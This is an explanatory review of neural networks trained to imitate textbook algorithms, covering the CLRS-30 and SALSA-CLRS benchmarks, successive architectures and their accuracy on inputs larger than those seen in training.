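# How neural networks trained to execute algorithms on small inputs perform on larger ones

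## What is a neural algorithmic reasoner, and how is it tested on larger inputs?

A neural algorithmic reasoner is a neural network trained to carry out a known algorithm, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest routes through a road map. The training data come from running the textbook version, called the reference algorithm, on small, randomly generated inputs, usually of about 16 items. Researchers then test whether the network still gives correct answers on larger inputs, an ability called size generalization. Networks often fail this test, and one that is nearly perfect on new inputs of the training size can fail on inputs four times as large.

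Algorithms make a clean test because a correct algorithm stays correct as inputs grow. A textbook algorithm comes with a precondition, which is an assumption about the input, and a postcondition, which is a guarantee about the output. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) uses the example of sorting, where the input is a finite list of integers and the output is the same integers in ascending order. The guarantee holds for lists of any length. A neural network has no such guarantee at larger sizes, or even for every input of one size. Experimenters can also generate as many test inputs as they need, at any size the algorithm can handle in reasonable time, and run the algorithm to get the exact answers. A wrong prediction is therefore the network's mistake, not a labelling error. In most situations where people would like to train on easy cases and rely on the outputs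 for hard ones, they don't have exact answers for the hard cases.

The field took its present form in 2019, when *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues) trained networks to imitate the individual steps of three graph algorithms. Most earlier work had trained only on final solutions. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. Breadth-first search finds the nodes reachable from a starting node, Bellman–Ford finds shortest paths, and Prim's algorithm finds the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the nodes. The paper trained the networks on graphs of 20 nodes and tested them on graphs of 50 and 100, and in one experiment on up to 1,500. It compared this to the situation of a programmer, who can check only small graphs by hand but expects the program to work on graphs of any size.

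Two years later Veličković and Blundell named the programme and gave it a larger aim. Classical algorithms need tidy inputs, which are seldom available in practice. Their example is a 1955 study of railway bottlenecks, which had to reduce everything about a stretch of track to one capacity number and described estimating that number as largely an art. Veličković and Blundell proposed to train a network on synthetic inputs until it imitates the algorithm, freeze its central part, and attach new input and output layers that accept raw data such as live traffic measurements. The plan assumes that the frozen part contains something like the algorithm, which is not the case if it works only at the sizes it was trained on.

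Anyone who has an algorithm can run it directly instead of training a network to imitate it. In *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, a retrospective essay in The Gradient, Petar Veličković quotes a reviewer who was "just not sure that this research should even exist". He concedes the point for plain execution, where the algorithm will always do at least as well as its imitation. He also recalls that in 2019 his group thought of the task as little more than a neat benchmark, but such a benchmark is well suited to studying size generalization.

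### From an input to a graph

Sorting, string search and shortest paths have different inputs, so a common test needs a common format. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) chose graphs in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, reasoning that an algorithm manipulates a set of objects and the relations between them. For sorting, each element of the list becomes a node. For string matching, each character of both strings becomes a node, with a flag that marks which string it belongs to. Graph algorithms already have nodes. Some algorithms store a value for every pair of items, and these values go on the edges. One example is the search for the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest scalar multiplications. It stores the lowest count found so far for every stretch of the chain from one matrix to another.

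Each node also carries a position number. In the original benchmark, node $i$ of $n$ gets the value $(i-1)/n$, so that the network can recover the order of a list. When an algorithm could visit either of two nodes next, the reference run breaks the tie by taking the one with the smaller position number.

The answers are mostly pointers, with each node pointing to one node. In a sorting task, every element points to the element just before it in sorted order, and the smallest points to itself. In a shortest-path task, every node points to the previous node on its best route from the source, so following the pointers back gives the whole route. This format works for any number of nodes, and each pointer is either right or wrong. If the answers were numbers, such as path lengths, research groups could disagree on how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

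### Insertion sort of [5, 2, 4, 3, 1]

Besides the input and the answer, the benchmark records what the reference algorithm does on the way. A hint is the recorded intermediate state of the algorithm at one step, and the full sequence of states from input to output is a trajectory. Veličković and colleagues illustrate both with insertion sort, which takes the elements one at a time and slots each into its place among those already sorted. On the list [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] it passes through these orders:

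[5, 2, 4, 3, 1] → [2, 5, 4, 3, 1] → [2, 4, 5, 3, 1] → [2, 3, 4, 5, 1] → [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]

In the graph version, the five nodes stay in place and only their pointers change. The hints at each step are the predecessor pointers, a marker on the element being inserted (the iterator), and a marker on the element it goes in front of (the slot). The last five columns below show which node each element points to.

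| Step | Iterator | Slot | 5 points to | 2 points to | 4 points to | 3 points to | 1 points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At step 3, the order so far is 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, and the element to insert is 3. It belongs in front of 4, so 4 now points to 3, and 3 points to 2. The element 1, which used to point to 3, now points to 5. The other pointers stay the same. No insertion changes more than three pointers, however long the list, and a network that imitates the algorithm has to copy all the others forward without error. A list of 16 elements takes 15 insertions, and a list of 64 takes 63.

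A single recorded step can cover several steps of the textbook program. The program searches for the right slot with a loop that moves backwards through the list one place at a time. A network that compares all nodes at once can find the slot in a single step, so the benchmark leaves that loop out. Its designers tried to arrange every algorithm so that the network can predict the hint at step $t+1$ from the hint at step $t$ in one round of computation.

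Hints also specify which algorithm the network should imitate. Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort all return the same output for the same list, so only the hints distinguish them.

### The network

Nearly all of this work uses a three-part design called encode-process-decode. An encoder turns the input and the current hints into vectors. A processor then performs one step of computation on those vectors, and a decoder turns the result into the next hints or, at the end, the answer. The processor holds most of the network's capacity and runs once per step of the algorithm, with the same weights each time.

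Inside the processor, nodes exchange information by message passing: each node combines what it receives from its neighbours and updates its own vector. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, write one step as follows. Let $x_i^{(t)}$ be the encoded input and hints at node $i$, $e_{ij}^{(t)}$ the same for the pair $(i,j)$, and $g^{(t)}$ the same for the graph as a whole. Let $h_i^{(t-1)}$ be the carried state, the vector that node $i$ keeps from the previous step, which starts at zero. Then

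$$z_i^{(t)} = x_i^{(t)} \,\Vert\, h_i^{(t-1)}$$

$$m_i^{(t)} = \max_{1 \le j \le n} f_m\!\left(z_i^{(t)}, z_j^{(t)}, e_{ij}^{(t)}, g^{(t)}\right)$$

$$h_i^{(t)} = f_r\!\left(z_i^{(t)}, m_i^{(t)}\right)$$

The first line joins the new information to the carried state. In the second, a small neural network $f_m$ computes a message from every node $j$ to node $i$, and these messages are merged into one vector by taking the maximum of each entry. This merging rule is called the aggregation, and other versions use a sum, a mean or a weighted average instead. In the third line, a second small network $f_r$ computes the updated state. In the model of Ibarz and colleagues, the vectors have 128 entries, and every node sends messages to every other, even when the input graph has few edges. Other processors pass messages only along edges given by the input or the hints.

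Bellman–Ford shows why this design suits algorithms. At each step the algorithm updates its estimate $d_i$ of the distance from the source to node $i$ by the rule

$$d_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(d_i,\ \min_{j}\,(d_j + w_{ji})\right)$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the length of the edge from $j$ to $i$. The estimates play the part of the carried state, the addition $d_j + w_{ji}$ corresponds to a message, and the minimum over neighbours corresponds to the aggregation (a maximum does the same job once the signs are flipped). So the network has to learn one addition and one comparison, and the architecture supplies the rest.

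The three equations don't depend on $n$, so the same weights can run on 16 nodes or 1,000, for as many steps as the algorithm needs. An ordinary stack of layers, each with its own weights, would fix the amount of computation in advance, and The Gradient gives this as the reason for repeating a single processor. But the network may not be correct at every size. At 64 nodes, the maximum is over 64 messages instead of the 16 in training, and errors can build up over more steps.

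### Losses, teacher forcing and the number of steps

To predict a pointer, the decoder computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every pair of nodes, and node $i$ points to the $j$ with the highest score. If the true target is $y_i$, the loss for that node is the cross-entropy

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{i y_i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_{ij})}$$

which is small when the true target's score stands well above the others. Yes-or-no labels use the two-class version of the same loss. Numbers, which occur only in inputs and hints, use squared error. With $K$ hints recorded over $T$ steps and $M$ outputs, Ibarz and colleagues minimise the sum of two averages:

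$$L = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell^{\,\text{hint}}_{k,t} \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell^{\,\text{output}}_{m}$$

Without the hint term, the network learns only from inputs and answers, and has to learn its own intermediate steps. Some researchers prefer this, and researchers disagree about whether the hint term improves accuracy on larger inputs.

Hints are targets for the decoder and also inputs to the next step. At test time, the network has only its own predicted hints, so if it misplaces the slot marker at step 3, step 4 starts from a wrong state. Training can use the true hints as inputs instead, which is called teacher forcing. This keeps training stable because an early error cannot spoil the rest of the trajectory, but the network is not trained to work from slightly wrong states.

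The original CLRS-30 models used teacher forcing about half the time, feeding in the true hint with probability 0.5 at each step. According to Ibarz and colleagues, without this the losses tended to grow without limit along a trajectory whenever the hints included numbers. They stabilised training in other ways, mainly by choosing the initial weights carefully and capping the size of gradient updates, and then dropped teacher forcing. Restoring it made accuracy on larger inputs much worse for the sorting algorithms and for Kruskal's algorithm, which builds a minimum spanning tree. It helped on one task, simple string matching.

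The standard setup also helps the network by using the length of the recorded hint sequence to set the number of processor steps, at test time as well as in training. Someone therefore has to run the reference algorithm on each test instance to determine when the network should stop. This is no obstacle on a benchmark, but a problem with no reference algorithm to run would need another way to set the number of steps. The 2019 system of Veličković and colleagues instead used a small extra network to estimate, from the node states after each step, the probability that the algorithm had finished. The system ran for at most as many steps as there were nodes.

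### The CLRS-30 benchmark

By 2022 each research group was generating its own data, which made results hard to compare. CLRS-30 addressed this with a shared set of thirty algorithms from *Introduction to Algorithms*, and takes its name from the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook. The designers started from 94 algorithms and data structures in the book. They left out NP-hard problems, which have no known fast exact method, because they wanted reliable answers for large inputs. They also left out tasks with numerical answers, data structures that do not solve a task by themselves, and algorithms such as merge sort that need extra memory beyond the items in the input. The remaining algorithms fall into eight classes.

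| Class | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Sorting | Insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort |
| Searching | Minimum, binary search, quickselect |
| Divide and conquer | Maximum subarray |
| Greedy | Activity selection, task scheduling |
| Dynamic programming | Matrix chain order, longest common subsequence, optimal binary search tree |
| Graphs | Depth-first search, breadth-first search, topological sort, articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, Kruskal, Prim, Bellman–Ford, Dijkstra, shortest paths in acyclic graphs, Floyd–Warshall |
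| Strings | Naïve string matching, Knuth–Morris–Pratt |
| Geometry | Segment intersection, Graham scan, Jarvis' march |

Every task selected for the benchmark has a fast exact solution. The harder tests therefore only use longer inputs, and the benchmark can't show how a model would perform on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

For each algorithm, the standard data consist of 1,000 training trajectories on inputs of 16 nodes, 32 validation trajectories also at 16, and 32 test trajectories at 64. The validation set is in-distribution, meaning it is drawn from the same source as the training data, and the test set is out-of-distribution. When the answer is a single item for the whole input instead of one per node, the benchmark supplies 64 times as many trajectories to compensate. Numbers in the inputs are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Most input graphs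 are Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each pair of nodes independently has an edge with a fixed probability. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) points out that this probability is 0.5 in most cases. At that probability, the average number of neighbours per node rises from 7.5 in training graphs to 31.5 in test graphs, so the test changes how connected each node is as well as the number of nodes.

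The original baselines trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 32 trajectories and kept the version of the network that did best on validation, without using larger inputs to choose it.

Later work has relaxed the restrictions on training data. Ibarz and colleagues generate new examples throughout training instead of using the original fixed set of 1,000. They mix sizes up to 16 nodes, vary the edge probability, and replace the evenly spaced position numbers with random ones in the same order. They still test on 64 nodes. Because the two setups use different amounts and kinds of training data, comparing scores between them is not purely a comparison of architectures.

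### Node accuracy and graph accuracy

The benchmark's official score is micro-F1, which pools all predictions for an algorithm and computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

from the true positives, false positives and false negatives. For pointers this is just the share that are right, because each wrong pointer counts once as a false positive (the node it picked) and once as a false negative (the node it missed). It differs from plain accuracy for yes-or-no labels. An articulation point is a node whose removal would split a connected part of the graph, and a network that never marks one scores zero, however many ordinary nodes it correctly leaves unmarked.

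Node accuracy is the share of individual node predictions that are right. Mahdavi and colleagues also define a stricter measure, graph accuracy, which counts an instance as solved only if every node is right. The two can differ widely. If node accuracy were 99% and errors were independent, about 85% of 16-node instances would be entirely correct, but only about 53% of 64-node instances. Real errors need not be independent. At 64 nodes, the same node accuracy could give a graph accuracy as low as 36% if no instance had more than one error, or as high as 99% if the errors were concentrated in the 1% of instances where every node was wrong.

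Which measure matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a rough ranking can accept a few misplaced elements. But a single wrong pointer means that a list is not sorted, and in a shortest-path tree it can misroute every node whose path runs through it. Most published scores on CLRS-30 are micro-F1 or node accuracy, which are more forgiving than graph accuracy. For most algorithms, the standard test set has 32 instances, so graph accuracy on it can change only in steps of about three percentage points.

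## How accurate are the networks at four times the training size?

For networks trained on inputs of at most 16 items, the average CLRS-30 score at 64 items rose from about 50% in 2022 to about 97% in 2026. A good part of this rise comes from changes to the training data. Scores differ widely between tasks. The two strongest networks make almost no errors in sorting, but one of them gets more than a quarter of the pointers wrong in depth-first search.

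### The fall from 16 to 64 items

Veličković and colleagues compared five processors in 2022. The most accurate at the training size of 16 nodes was a message-passing network that sends messages between all nodes. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) lists this network's score on each task at that size. The scores average 96.63%, and only those for Floyd–Warshall, quickselect and longest common subsequence are below 90%.

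At 64 nodes, the same network averaged 44.99%. Between the training size and 64 nodes, its mean score fell from about 95% to 11.83% on the four sorting algorithms and from 99.9% to 3.21% on the two string-matching algorithms.

The best average at 64 nodes was 50.84%, from a pointer graph network, which passes messages only along the edges that the input or the hints mark as important. A message-passing network that sends messages between all nodes averaged 5.9 points less. Veličković and colleagues suggest that such a network has more freedom to fit accidental features of the training inputs, such as their size. But 5.6 of the 5.9 points come from a single task, maximum subarray (finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum), on which the pointer network scored 65.23% and the message-passing network 20.30%. This task has a large effect because the averages give equal weight to each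 of the eight classes of algorithm, and it is the only task in its class. If every task counts equally, the averages are about 52.3% for the pointer network and 51.0% for the message-passing network. Later papers average over tasks, so 51.0% is the right starting point for comparisons with them.

### Changes to training, decoding and encoding

Later in 2022, Ibarz and colleagues reached 80.04% with Triplet-GMPNN, a network whose processor also handles groups of three nodes. Much of their work was on training. They used fresh examples of mixed sizes, randomised the position numbers and dropped teacher forcing. They also removed a hint that, in eleven of the algorithms, only gave the order of the nodes, which never changed during a run. A network could memorise that order for the training sizes, so they supplied it as an input instead.

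Ibarz and colleagues also changed how the network gives its answer in sorting tasks. Each element has a pointer to the one before it, and in a correct answer no two elements come directly after the same element. The original decoder chose each pointer separately, and in early experiments on longer lists the pointers often failed to form a valid order. Ibarz and colleagues linked the first element to the last, so that the correct pointers form a permutation, and used a separate marker to record which element comes first. The new decoder makes all the scores in its table positive, then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. This procedure, the Sinkhorn operator, pushes the network towards answers in which every element has exactly one predecessor and one successor. With all the changes together, the mean score on sorting rose to 75.6%.

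Triplet-GMPNN still scored below 50% on some tasks, including heapsort (49.13%), Floyd–Warshall (48.52%), strongly connected components (43.43%), Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching (19.51%) and quickselect (0.47%), which finds the median of a list without sorting all of it.

The next gains in the average were smaller. G-ForgetNet, which Montgomery Bohde and colleagues published in 2024, reached 82.89% by discarding the carried state. It improved topological sort from 87.27% to 99.92% and simple string matching from 78.67% to 97.02%. But it scored 74.31% on depth-first search, where Triplet-GMPNN had been perfect, and lost 12 points on quicksort. Another 2024 network, by Kaijia Xu and Petar Veličković, replaced the maximum over messages with a recurrent network. Its average was 75.78%, but it scored 87.08% on quickselect, where G-ForgetNet had scored 6.30%. Changing the aggregation could therefore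 fix even a large failure on one task, but it lowered accuracy on others.

Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, worked on the encoder. In most earlier systems, the encoder is a simple linear layer for each hint, and training gives no direct sign of whether an error began there or in the processor. Their system, ReNAR, gives the encoder a message-passing layer of its own. It also adds a second set of decoders that try to recover the current state from the encoder's vectors, before the processor has touched them. The training loss becomes

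$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(L^{(t)}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L^{(t)}_{\text{reconstruction}}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The second term penalises an encoder that loses part of the state. ReNAR raised the average of the baseline from 83.63% to 87.11%. A variant that hides some features of the state, so that the encoder must infer them from the others, reached 88.41%. Since these gains came without a new processor, at least some of the errors at 64 nodes must have had their source in the encoder or the loss.

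### One vector for every pair of items

The two networks with the highest averages both keep a vector for every ordered pair of items, instead of one for every item. They update each pair through a third item in the middle. The idea comes from the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distance between every two nodes. The algorithm takes each node $j$ in turn as a possible stopover and applies

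$$d_{ik} \leftarrow \min\left(d_{ik},\ d_{ij} + d_{jk}\right)$$

to every pair $(i,k)$. If the road from A to C is 9 km long, but A to B is 3 km and B to C is 4 km, the entry for A and C drops from 9 to 7. The algorithm has to remember $n^2$ distances. A network that keeps vectors only for nodes must fit all the distances from a node into that node's vector, whose length stays the same while the number of distances grows.

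FloydNet, the network of Yu and colleagues, has the same pattern but learns how to combine the two legs. Let $R_{ik}$ be the vector for the pair $(i,k)$. For each middle item $j$, the network computes a key and a value from the two legs, and a query from the pair itself:

$$q_{ik} = W_Q R_{ik}$$

$$\kappa_{ijk} = W_{K,1} R_{ij} + W_{K,2} R_{jk}$$

$$\nu_{ijk} = W_{V,1} R_{ij} + W_{V,2} R_{jk}$$

The match between query and key determines how much weight each middle item gets, and the update is the weighted average of the values:

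$$\alpha_{ijk} = \frac{\exp\left(q_{ik}\cdot\kappa_{ijk}/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{p}\exp\left(q_{ik}\cdot\kappa_{ipk}/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad o_{ik} = \sum_j \alpha_{ijk}\,\nu_{ijk}$$

Each $W$ is a learned matrix, and $d$ is the length of the query. Floyd–Warshall processes the stopovers one at a time, whereas FloydNet processes them all at once and repeats the update in each layer.

FloydNet averages 96.64%. It scores 96.20% on the Floyd–Warshall task, about twice Triplet-GMPNN's score, and sorts every test list correctly with all four sorting algorithms.

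The work grows with the cube of the input size because each layer has to consider every pair of items with every middle item. That makes 4,096 combinations at 16 items and 262,144 at 64, so an input four times as large takes 64 times the work. With one message for each pair, the increase would be 16-fold. Yu and colleagues reduced the memory needed with a program that never stores all the combinations at once. At 256 items, their original program took 61.5 times as long as the new one and used 31.6 times the memory. The number of combinations is still the same, which they say rules out direct use on graphs with millions of nodes.

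Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, uses the same pairs and middle items in what he calls the general block, but combines the middle items differently. In half of the block's channels, one learned yes-or-no test $A$ checks the first leg and another, $B$, checks the second. The block counts the middle items that pass both:

$$N(i,k) = \sum_j A(i,j)\,B(j,k)$$

Some channels work in pairs, and each pair passes on only whether one count is larger than the other and whether they are equal. The remaining channels store the strength of the best middle item as a real number. The same block runs eight times with the same weights and has 146,552 parameters, while FloydNet has 73.3 million parameters and 32 layers.

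With one model per task and no hints, the general block averages 97.04%. This is higher than FloydNet's published average, but the lead depends on a few large differences, as the general block scores higher on 10 tasks, ties on 7 and scores lower on 13. It scores 19 points higher than FloydNet on quickselect and 8 points higher on matrix chain order, but 27 points lower on depth-first search.

Mohsenvand's single block for all thirty tasks averages 97.20%, slightly more than his separate models. Ibarz and colleagues had already found in 2022 that one network could match separate ones on average. Mohsenvand also changed the input for task scheduling, where the score rose from 91.85% to 99.07%, so the small lead is not evidence that training on the tasks together improves accuracy. A general block trained with the same encoding scored 99.34% on task scheduling, which would bring the average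 for separate models to about 97.4%.

Mohsenvand tested how much of the progress comes from pair vectors by giving his network one vector per item instead and leaving the way it combines messages unchanged. On twelve tasks, including sorting and shortest paths from one source, the scores stayed within half a point of those with pair vectors. On the other eighteen, the average was 61.31%, against 97.40% with pair vectors. The test used one seed, and some of the pair scores come from versions with extra built-in steps, but the gap is very large. Pair vectors are not enough for high accuracy, though. The Edge Transformer, an earlier network that also updates pairs through a middle item, averages 80.13% in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, about the same as Triplet-GMPNN.

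### Scores by class of algorithm

The table gives mean scores in percent at 64 items. The means for the last four networks come from the per-task scores in the papers by Yu and colleagues and by Mohsenvand. The general block is the version with one model per task.

| Class (number of tasks) | Message passing, 2022 | Triplet-GMPNN, 2022 | G-ForgetNet, 2024 | FloydNet, 2026 | General block, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
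| Sorting (4) | 11.8 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Searching (3) | 41.2 | 58.8 | 63.8 | 91.6 | 99.6 |
| Divide and conquer (1) | 20.3 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| Greedy (2) | 82.4 | 91.2 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Dynamic programming (3) | 65.1 | 82.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 92.7 |
| Graphs (12) | 62.8 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Strings (2) | 3.2 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Geometry (3) | 73.1 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
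| All thirty tasks | 51.0 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 96.6 | 97.0 |

Sorting and string matching were the worst classes in 2022 and are now among the best. Divide and conquer and dynamic programming have the lowest scores in both 2026 columns. In these two classes, the answer depends on adding or multiplying numbers and comparing the results.

### Tasks that still lose accuracy

The general block's lowest score is 72.97%, on depth-first search, which follows each branch of a graph as far as it goes before turning back. Triplet-GMPNN scored 100% on this task in 2022, but it learned from hints. FloydNet scores 100% with hints and 75.10% without them. Each step of the search depends on everything already visited, and eight passes are too few to follow it through 64 nodes. Mohsenvand trained the general block with more passes and ran it for 64 at test time, which raised the score to 86.75%. He attributes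 the remaining errors to drift in the carried state.

The general block scored 89.00% on task scheduling, where the task is to choose which jobs to finish on time, given their deadlines and the penalties for missing them. According to Mohsenvand, it erred because it had learned to include any job with a large deadline, which was correct for every training input but not for the larger test inputs. Dividing the deadlines by the number of jobs removed most of the errors.

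Strongly connected components are groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. In this task, each node must point to one particular member of its group. FloydNet (90.07%) and the general block (90.61%) both get about a tenth of the pointers wrong. Mohsenvand found that most wrong answers point to the wrong member of the right group. One entry point, a node where edges from other groups arrive, is mistaken for another. The 16-node training graphs seldom contain a group with several entry points, so the network gets little practice choosing between them.

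He tested this explanation on his cold block, which is a stricter version of the general block and passes on only comparisons. It scored 90.02% after standard training and 98.21% after training on graphs rich in such groups. He then searched for useful graphs without relying on the explanation, using a program that changed small graphs one edge at a time and kept those on which three trained models disagreed. Training on these gave 97.12%. The training graphs were small in both cases, so for this task most of the lost accuracy came from which small graphs the network was trained on.

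The dynamic programming tasks have a different problem. An optimal binary search tree arranges a sorted list so that lookups take the fewest steps on average, given how often each item is wanted. The general block scores 82.71% on this task, FloydNet 82.87% and G-ForgetNet 83.58%, so accuracy has hardly changed since 2024. The textbook solution is a short recurrence that computes the best tree for every stretch of the list from the best trees for shorter stretches. Mohsenvand concludes that gradient descent doesn't find this recurrence from the answers. To check whether the training inputs contained enough information, he tested all 219,672 programs in a small language on 200 of those inputs. The six that fitted were all versions of the textbook recurrence, and all were right on the whole 64-item test set. The small inputs were therefore enough to rule out every other program in that language,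 but he designed the language knowing the solution, so the search doesn't show that a learner could have found it unaided. Maximum subarray, at 87.86%, may well have the same problem, since his network became exact on both tasks once he wrote the recurrences into it.

The two leading networks no longer fail at string matching or segment intersection (deciding whether two line segments cross), scoring above 99% on all three tasks. The cold block still fails on them, because string matching requires carrying a count along the text and segment intersection requires multiplying coordinates.

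### How far the scores can be compared

Different training data can change the average by several points even when the network stays the same. Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet twice with the same settings. It averaged 90.13% when trained on the benchmark's fixed data and 96.64% when trained on an unlimited supply of new examples. On Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching, the score rose from 27.37% to 99.43%, a larger gain than any change of architecture had achieved on that task. Mohsenvand used 80,000 examples at each of five sizes from 4 to 16 items. The 2022 baselines had only the fixed 1,000 examples per task, so the fair comparison with them is FloydNet's 90.13%. That is still some 38 points higher than the best baseline, and 10 points higher than Triplet-GMPNN, even though Triplet-GMPNN had fresh examples.

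The inputs also differ in more than the position numbers. On five of the graph tasks, the general block receives both the original edge weights and a copy rescaled to each graph's own units. The rescaled weights stay in the range the network was trained on when the graph grows, so part of the adaptation to a larger input happens before the network runs.

FloydNet's 96.64% average combines twenty scores from runs without hints and ten from runs with them. On eight of those ten tasks, the run with hints scored higher. Without hints on any task, FloydNet averages 94.81%, which is the figure to compare with the general block's 97.04%. Scores without hints have also improved a great deal since 2022, when Mahdavi and colleagues averaged 63.24%, even when taking the best of three processors for each task.

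Choices made after seeing test results can also raise a score. Mohsenvand reports an average of 97.98% when each task uses either the general block or the cold block, chosen according to his theory. He changed some of these choices after the first results came in, and the ones he had written down beforehand average 94.77%. The 97.04% score used one configuration for all thirty tasks, so it doesn't depend on choices for individual tasks. But that configuration was the last of a series, and he had scored the earlier ones on the official test inputs. He therefore generated new test inputs, on which the shared block scored 97.06%, close to its official 97.20%.

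The 0.4-point gap between the general block and FloydNet's published average is too small to settle which is better. FloydNet's score on quickselect had a standard deviation of 8 points over three runs, and an 8-point change on one task moves the thirty-task average by almost 0.3 points.

General-purpose language models can now solve many of these tasks too. In November 2026 Mohsenvand gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI reasoning model, text versions of eight of the tasks, with eight inputs per task at each size and no tools. Its answers were exactly right on all 64 questions at 16 items and on 63 of 64 at 64 items. Every prompt included two solved examples of the same size, and the model's training was not limited to small inputs, so this did not test size generalization in the benchmark's sense. On the graph tasks at 64 items, the model wrote between 3,759 and 23,575 tokens (words or pieces of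 words) per answer, whereas the general block takes about 90 milliseconds on a laptop.

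## What happens at sizes far beyond the standard test?

The CLRS-30 test measures accuracy at only one larger size, 64 items. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) trained three networks on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 1,600. At the largest sizes, the networks often got most individual nodes right but solved almost no graph completely. How fast accuracy fell depended heavily on the algorithm and the kind of graph.

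### Running the network for longer

A larger input usually takes more steps, so a network must be able to run for longer than it did in training. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tested this on recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Their tasks were prefix sums, mazes and chess puzzles. In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of bits and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0), so 1011 becomes 1101. In the maze task, it marks the route through a picture of a maze. After training on easy problems with few iterations, the networks solved harder ones by running for more iterations with the same weights.

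The gains didn't last if the network kept running. In 2022 Arpit Bansal, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues found that accuracy broke down after many iterations, a problem they called overthinking. They made two changes. The first, recall, supplies the original problem $x$ again at every iteration, so that the update $h_t = f(h_{t-1})$ becomes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x)$$

Without recall, the only copy of the problem is in the carried state, and the network can lose it there. The second change, progressive loss, starts training from partly finished work. The network runs for a random number of iterations that do not count towards learning, then for a random number that do. This loss is mixed with the ordinary one:

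$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{full run}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{progressive}}$$

The network therefore can't rely on the iteration number and has to learn a step that improves any partial solution. With both changes, accuracy held up over many more iterations, and the networks solved much larger problems. Later that year, Cem Anil, Ashwini Pokle and colleagues linked success on harder problems to whether a network settles into the same final state from different starting states.

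Florian Grötschla, Joël Mathys and Roger Wattenhofer brought this approach to graphs, also in 2022. Their recurrent graph network worked on graphs up to 1,000 times the training size, according to Minder and colleagues. The tasks were simple: prefix sums, finding a path, and computing each node's distance from a marked node.

*Flood and Echo Net* (Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) used the same three tasks but changed the order in which nodes exchange messages. In ordinary message passing, every node updates at every step, and information moves one edge per step. In a Flood and Echo Net, a wave of messages starts at one node, the origin, and moves outwards until it reaches the whole graph. A second wave then returns to the origin. Only the nodes at the front of the wave are active.

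On a path of 1,000 nodes, ordinary message passing needs 999 rounds and about two million messages to carry information from one end to the other. Sending a single wave of messages along the path and back takes only 1,998 messages. But the information still passes through 999 updates in a row before it reaches the far end, so small errors in the updates can add up.

Mathys and colleagues found that the wave pattern improved accuracy on larger graphs, both on the synthetic tasks and on SALSA-CLRS. However, an ordinary program outside the network first computes every node's distance from the origin to determine when each node should be active. In breadth-first search, the origin can be the source, in which case each node's correct pointer goes to a neighbour one step closer to the source. The order in which the wave activates nodes already distinguishes those neighbours from the rest, so the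 network only has to choose among them.

### The SALSA-CLRS benchmark

The original benchmark can't easily go to 1,600 nodes, because its models send messages between all pairs of nodes and run out of memory. SALSA-CLRS sends messages only along the edges of the input graph, and its graphs have few edges. This restricts it to algorithms that can work by passing information between neighbours. Minder and colleagues kept four from CLRS-30:

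- breadth-first search
- depth-first search
- Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths
- Prim's algorithm, here used to find the spanning tree with the largest total weight

Two added tasks come from distributed computing. One is to find a maximal independent set, a set of nodes with no edges between them to which no other node can be added. The other is to compute the eccentricity of a source node, its distance to the farthest node. Eccentricity is the only task whose answer is a number, and the network's output must match that number after rounding.

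The graphs come from three families. In the Erdős–Rényi graphs, the edge probability is $c \ln n / n$, with $c$ drawn between 1 and 2, which is just enough to keep most graphs connected. A graph of 1,600 nodes then has roughly 5,900 to 11,800 edges out of 1.28 million possible. The average number of neighbours rises only from about 4 at 16 nodes to about 11 at 1,600. Watts–Strogatz graphs start as a ring in which each node has edges to its nearest 4, 6 or 8 neighbours, and the generator redirects between 5% and 20% of the edges to random nodes. Delaunay graphs join random points in the plane into triangles, so they look something like road maps, and their nodes have fewer than six neighbours on average.

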